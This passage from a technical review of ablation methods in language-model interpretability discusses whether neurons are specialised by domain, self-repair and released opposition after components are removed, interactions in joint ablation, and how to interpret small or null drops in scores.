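This is a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. Ablating each set of neurons lowers scores in its own domain far more than in others, so differences in overall damage can't explain the pattern. Difficulty isn't a plausible explanation either, because average accuracy before ablation was between 81% and 85% in every domain. A loss of one unit on the logistic scale would lower a score of 81% by about 20 points and a score of 85% by about 17, which is far too small a difference to explain the tenfold contrast in the table.

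The comparison also controls for importance. The neurons from another domain are equal in number and were selected in the same way, so, unlike random neurons, they matter a great deal to some task.

The selected neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains. When Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, only the division between language and everything else appeared. GPT-2 can also represent the meanings of the words, so shared vocabulary probably isn't the whole reason that tasks in a domain share neurons.

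Some tasks within a domain are very similar, such as arithmetic problems in different formats. The average of 25.9% includes these, so it may overstate how far damage spreads between less similar tasks, such as from arithmetic to logic. The results for social reasoning are also weaker than the overall average suggests. A drop of 7.9% against 2.0% still favours specialisation, but most of the accuracy remained.

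### Is there a set of components just for reasoning?

Both of these experiments required answers of about one token. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra used written solutions to GSM8K problems to look for components specific to reasoning. Mishra measured each component's raw importance as the rise in the loss on the reasoning after the component was removed, then subtracted a matched baseline measured on text without reasoning, so that components important to all text would rank lower.

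For attention heads, the resulting ranking was mostly noise. Mishra computed it separately on two halves of the data, and the two versions differed from each other about as much as the ranking differed from raw importance. The ratio of these differences was 1.00, 1.08 and 0.97 for the top 5%, 10% and 20% of heads. The baseline may have been a poor match for the reasoning, so Mishra also tried a baseline of solutions with shuffled contents, which keeps the length and token types. This brought the ranking closer to raw importance, with a rank correlation of 0.509.

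For groups of neurons, Mishra compared the damage directly. The table gives the increase in the loss on reasoning after removing the highest-ranked neurons.

| Share of neurons removed | Ranked by reasoning-specific importance | Ranked by raw importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Removing random groups raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085. Mishra concludes that the components specific to reasoning are largely the generally important ones, and that engineers who want to preserve reasoning should protect the generally important components.

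The advice to engineers follows from these numbers, but the claim about specialisation needs another measurement, because the table covers only the damage to reasoning. If removing the reasoning-specific neurons raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.01, while removing the generally important ones raised it by 0.70, the first set would be highly specialised, even though removing it does less harm to reasoning. Mishra tested only one model family, so other models may behave differently.

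Shomali and colleagues report an apparently clear case of selective damage. They zeroed the weights that ranked highly on GSM8K but not on a comparison benchmark, either RACE or MMLU. The table shows the share of each English score that remained when they selected from the top 1% of weights in each layer.

| Model | Comparison benchmark | GSM8K score kept | Comparison score kept | Comparison score kept above chance |
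|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | RACE | 4% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 7% | 88% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | RACE | 3% | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 3% | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RACE | 2% | 95% | 89% |

The gap is large even after correcting for chance, but the way the weights were selected partly guarantees it. The set excludes weights that rank highly on RACE, so removing it is bound to lower the RACE score less than removing every weight that ranks highly on GSM8K would. A fairer test would use RACE to choose the weights and measure the side effects on MMLU or another benchmark not used to choose them.

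Damage to the model's ability to write could produce the same scores, because only GSM8K requires a written solution. The effect also becomes less selective as more weights are removed. When Shomali and colleagues removed the top 5% of weights from Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept only 39% of its above-chance MMLU score.

Two further results make a general breakdown less likely. Removing random portions of the selected weights lowered the GSM8K score roughly in proportion to the size of the portion, so the collapse doesn't come from a few critical weights that happened to be in the set. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.2-1B by up to 9.7% of its original value, mainly by correcting arithmetic, while RACE and MMLU scores barely changed. General damage wouldn't produce such a gain, though the gain is small, at about 7 more correct answers out of 200.

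### Do these findings conflict?

Han and colleagues describe language models as modular, while Li and Subramani report that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks aren't specific to their tasks. The size of the unit explains most of this disagreement, because both teams found that neurons are fairly specific.

Each MLP block in Qwen3-4B contains 9,728 neurons. If two unrelated tasks each used 10 random neurons in a block, they would share an average of 0.01 neurons, so ablating one task's neurons would almost never remove any of the other's. But removing the whole block would hurt both tasks. A component can therefore be general-purpose as a whole and contain specialised parts.

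Li and Subramani show the change within a single experiment, using the same models and tasks at both levels. But ablating a circuit that includes many MLP blocks also removes far more of the network than ablating a few recurring neurons, and larger ablations are more likely to cause general damage. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with thresholds from 0.05% to 5% of neurons and report the same pattern, which is evidence against general damage as the explanation.

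The choice of replacement value explains little. Han and colleagues mainly used counterfactual ablation, which preserves whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common, so it could have made the damage look more selective than it is. But they got similar results with zeros and means. In Li and Subramani's experiments, switching from zeros to means only raised the average gap for heads and MLP blocks from 0.7 to 1.6 points under EAP-IG and from 5.4 to 6.9 under RelP.

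How researchers select the components probably matters more. Both teams looked for neurons whose values differ between two prompts with different answers. A neuron that causes later layers to produce a number would have the same value for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so this method would miss it even if removing it badly impaired addition. Mishra ranked components by the loss after removing them, which would put such a neuron near the top. Comparing matched prompts tends to find components that determine the particular answer, which are more likely to be specific to a task than components needed to give any answer.

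The evidence still doesn't account for answer length, which is a serious gap. A 2.5% drop on one-token tasks in another domain can become a large drop on tasks with longer answers, because errors compound. If a written solution needed 20 correct steps and an ablation lowered the accuracy of each from 100% to 97.5%, the model would solve only about 60% of the problems. Neurons that look specific to language on short tests could then seem essential to mathematics on GSM8K.

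Han and colleagues read some longer outputs. Without the neurons for language tasks, the models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason. Without the neurons for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed text with wrong conclusions. This suggests that the separation can persist in longer text, but the evidence is an impression from reading examples rather than a score. Li and Subramani also warn that tasks with several steps or longer answers may behave differently from theirs.

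An experiment on written answers could settle much of this. Researchers could ablate neurons selected on short arithmetic problems and, separately, neurons selected on language tasks, and score the model each time on GSM8K problems and on summaries as long as its GSM8K answers. If ablating the arithmetic neurons gave the lower GSM8K score and ablating the language neurons gave the lower summary score, with all four scores well above the floor, the dissociation would extend to long answers. If ablating the language neurons gave the lower score on both tasks, the experiment would provide no evidence that the arithmetic neurons are specialised for mathematics.

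## What does a small drop, or none, show?

A small drop shows that the model can do the tested task almost as well without the component. It doesn't show that the component does nothing in the intact model, because other components may do the same job or change what they do once it is ablated.

Suppose a toy network has two components, A and B, which are both on in the intact network. The table shows the network's output if either component is enough to turn the output on (an OR network) and if both are needed (an AND network).

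| Ablated | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | On | On |
| A | On | Off |
| B | On | Off |
| A and B | Off | Off |

Ablating one component at a time makes both parts of the OR network look useless, although the output depends entirely on them. To find such redundancy, researchers use joint ablation, which removes several components at once. The interaction is the part of the joint drop that the single drops don't predict:

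interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

If on counts as 1 and off as 0, the interaction is 1 in the OR network and −1 in the AND network. It is 0 if the two components contribute independently.

When the score is accuracy, a positive interaction can also appear without any redundancy. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 units, and removing either of two unrelated components reduces that lead by 3. The model still answers correctly after either removal alone, but not after both, so the interaction in accuracy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In units of the lead, the interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. Calculating interactions from the lead is therefore safer.

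Another way to find redundant parts is to start with a model that lacks the information and restore one component at a time. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring either component A or component B is enough to bring back the output of an OR network, but an AND network needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most methods for finding circuits rely on removal, so they can't fully recover OR structures.

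Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A faster method is to remove the components already known to matter, then ablate each remaining one in the damaged model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this method to sentences like the one about Mary and John. It ablates three "name movers", the heads that copy the right name into the output, and measures how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads for this task. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when heads were ranked by this increase, but only 60% of the time when they were ranked by ordinary single ablation. Guessing would give 50%.

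Even the heads that do the job directly can look unimportant when ablated alone. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyses ten heads from the same circuit under mean ablation. Three had almost no effect on their own but contributed noticeably in pairs, and two of those three were name movers.

### Self-repair

"Interpretability in the Wild" (2022), the paper that first described this circuit, reports that ablating the name movers caused other heads, called backup name movers, to begin copying the right name. "Negative name movers", heads that normally work against the right name, did so less after the ablation. The paper suggests that dropout during training may have been the cause.

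In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers of attention heads by resampling.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's preferred token. Its total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

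Two changes in later layers explained the difference. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

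In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads and measured the effects on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it removes this 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

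Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and noisy. For most of the heads they studied, ablation still had some effect, and the amount of repair for a single head varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later component changes, then

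change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose the original logit is 10 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in the divisor offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 that was removed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the repair, which would be a smaller amount.

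This kind of repair matters less for accuracy than for logits. Dividing the final stream by a smaller number increases the differences between token logits but doesn't change their order, except through a fixed offset in some models. Final normalisation can therefore make a drop in the logit smaller without changing any multiple-choice answers.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the other 0.7 counts as repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP block often made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

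### Do other components take over, or stop opposing?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that one explanation is enough. They propose that the components that seem to repair the damage already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation removes this opposition. No component then has to detect a failure or take over the ablated component's function.

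They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one. They then set these neurons to various values and measured the contribution of later units, mostly neurons, to the verdict.

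Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value on a single scale, which they call the dose axis. Let a be a core neuron's value on the statement in question, a′ its value on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. A replacement value v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The neuron's original value is a dose of +1, the midpoint is 0 and the partner's value is −1. In the earlier example of a head that writes 12 for class A and 8 for class B, mean ablation is a dose of 0 for both classes, while zero ablation is a dose of −5 for class A and +5 for class B. Two ablations that researchers both describe as removing a component can therefore have very different doses.

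Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later unit's contribution to the right verdict follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is about −1.79 and γ is about −1.16, so the line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 at a dose of 0. This rise of 1.16 looks like repair of the damage, but the neuron's contribution counts against the right verdict throughout.

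A backup that switches on only after a failure should produce a different curve, flat at first and then rising. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The criterion concerned only the slope, not whether the response was linear. The new doses lay between those used for the fit, where any smooth curve would predict the responses well. A quadratic curve predicted them better than the line did, though the curvature was small. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that it is linear.

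They attribute to normalisation at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 30%, because they replaced the core's signal with its opposite, which need not shrink the residual stream. They say their figure doesn't apply to ablations that delete a signal.

They also tested ten later heads in GPT-2 small on the name task. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes, including five of the backup name movers. However, a negative slope means only that a head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakens. A head that always supports the right name, and supports it more when the name movers are gone, would also have a negative slope, and "backup" is a fair description of it. In the Mistral model, one counterweight contributes about +0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and +0.30 at a dose of 0. The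 label "counterweight" therefore covers some units that don't oppose the right answer.

The evidence covers only single-token answers and doses between −1 and +1. Ordinary ablations often fall outside that range, as mean-ablating one of GPT-2's name movers did for 40% of the prompt pairs. The response levels off beyond −1. None of this work tested written reasoning, so nobody knows how much of a small drop on GSM8K comes from released opposition.

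### What would decide between the accounts

Joint ablation can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit. In one network, a later component subtracts 0.7 whenever the head is active. In another, a later component adds 0.7 only when the head is missing. The table shows the change in the logit after each ablation.

| Ablated | Later component opposes the head | Later component is a backup |
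|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Later component | +0.7 | 0 |
| Both | −0.3 | −1.0 |

Ablating the head alone lowers the output by 0.3 in both networks. If the later component opposes the head, this drop correctly measures what the two together added to the intact output. If the later component is a backup, the drop understates the head's contribution, which was the full 1.0.

Both patterns may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that normally suppress the copied token did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal, which fits the idea of released opposition. Backup heads contributed more after the removals. Their contribution barely changed when the experimenters removed the ablated heads' signal only from the backups' own input, so the backups must respond to something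 that reaches them indirectly. The suppressing heads did respond to that narrower change.

The evidence on GPT-2's backup heads conflicts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that their effects grow once the name movers are removed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that the effects of four backup heads were about the same with and without the name movers, differing by at most 0.02. The two papers use different measures and different sets of heads, so it would be useful to apply both measures to the same heads.

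Dose curves for individual prompts would help too. Ahmad and colleagues tested their lines on averages over hundreds of prompts. If a backup switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still be close to a straight line, while individual curves would show the jumps. Researchers should also look for units that contribute nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out such units, and their method could miss them because it chooses units by the words those units promote or suppress.

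### Neurons whose effects don't add up

The effect of ablating a single neuron can be too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra compared removing groups of 100 neurons with removing each member alone, using the loss on written reasoning. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, so those neurons were useful together. But the sum of the members' separate effects was negative in all 50, which would mean that removing them should lower the loss.

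Mishra attributes this to cancellation, in which some neurons' effects offset others'. Cancellation alone can explain why a group's effect is small, but not why it has the opposite sign from the sum of the neurons' individual effects. An opposite sign requires either interactions between neurons, as in the OR network, or errors in the individual measurements.

Errors are a serious possibility. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, while a change no larger than a rounding error could shift the loss by about 0.0001. Random errors would make about half of the sums positive, so they can't explain 50 negative sums. But a consistent error of −0.00002 per neuron would add up to −0.002 over a group, which could be enough to explain them.

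Single-neuron rankings were also unrepeatable. When Mishra ranked neurons on two separate halves of the data, the correlation between the rankings was 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. A near-zero effect for one neuron therefore means that this experiment failed to measure the neuron's importance, and adding up many such results doesn't make them more informative.

### Why a score can rise

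Ablating a component can raise a score if the component works against the right answer. Kadem and Zheng describe several such cases in their review, including GPT-2's negative name movers. The size of the gain depends on which other components are active. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports a harm of 1.25 from one negative name mover in the intact model, but 0.62 after an earlier head is removed.

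A component that makes the model's preferred token less likely hurts performance when that token is right but may help when it is wrong, so it isn't necessarily a defect. A benchmark on which the model is usually right will mostly show the harm. Researchers should therefore also measure the loss on ordinary text before concluding that the model performs better without the component.

Normalisation can raise a logit as well. When Rushing and Nanda set one last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero, the right token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been adding to it. No attention or MLP layer came after the head, so only the change in the normalisation divisor could have caused this. Other increases come from the test itself, for example from a change in answer format or a baseline below chance.

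Chance is a likely explanation for an improved score when researchers test many components. Removing one of Mishra's randomly chosen early heads raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.6 points on 500 problems. If an ablation changes the outcome on a fifth of the problems, with as many gains as losses on average, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 4.6-point rise would be suggestive in a single test. But the model has 336 heads, and if none of them had a real effect, the best result from testing them all would still be a rise of about 6 points. Retesting the head on new problems would show whether the improvement is real.

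### When the absence of a drop is informative

An unchanged score is evidence only against drops large enough for the test to detect. Suppose that on a 100-question test, an ablation makes 10 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, so the score falls by 2 points. The 95% interval for the true change runs from a gain of about 6 points to a drop of about 10, so the ablation could have done no harm or lowered the score by a tenth of the questions. With the same proportions on 2,000 questions, the interval runs from a drop of about 0.1 points to a drop of about 3.9.

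Researchers should decide in advance how large a drop would matter, then use enough questions to rule it out. If 18% of outcomes change, getting an interval of 2 points on either side takes about 1,700 questions. Mishra calls a difference of −1.1 points between two pruning methods "unresolved" because its interval, from −18.6 to 21.2 points, is too wide to support a claim of no difference.

The baseline score also has to be well above chance, so that it has room to fall. If baseline accuracy is close to 100%, the change in the right answers' lead over the wrong ones is more informative than the change in accuracy.

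The task must also depend on what the component might do. Option scoring on MMLU often doesn't depend on what middle layers do. One way to check a test's sensitivity is to ablate a part of the same model that is already known to matter for the skill. If that doesn't lower the score either, the test provides little evidence about the component. The value that replaces the component's output must also remove the information being studied, which an average over very similar prompts may not do.

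Even a precise result of no drop shows only that removing the component doesn't lower the score while the others are in place. If ten heads each have no measurable effect when removed alone, researchers can test whether the model needs any of them by removing all ten together and comparing the result with removing ten random heads from the same layers.
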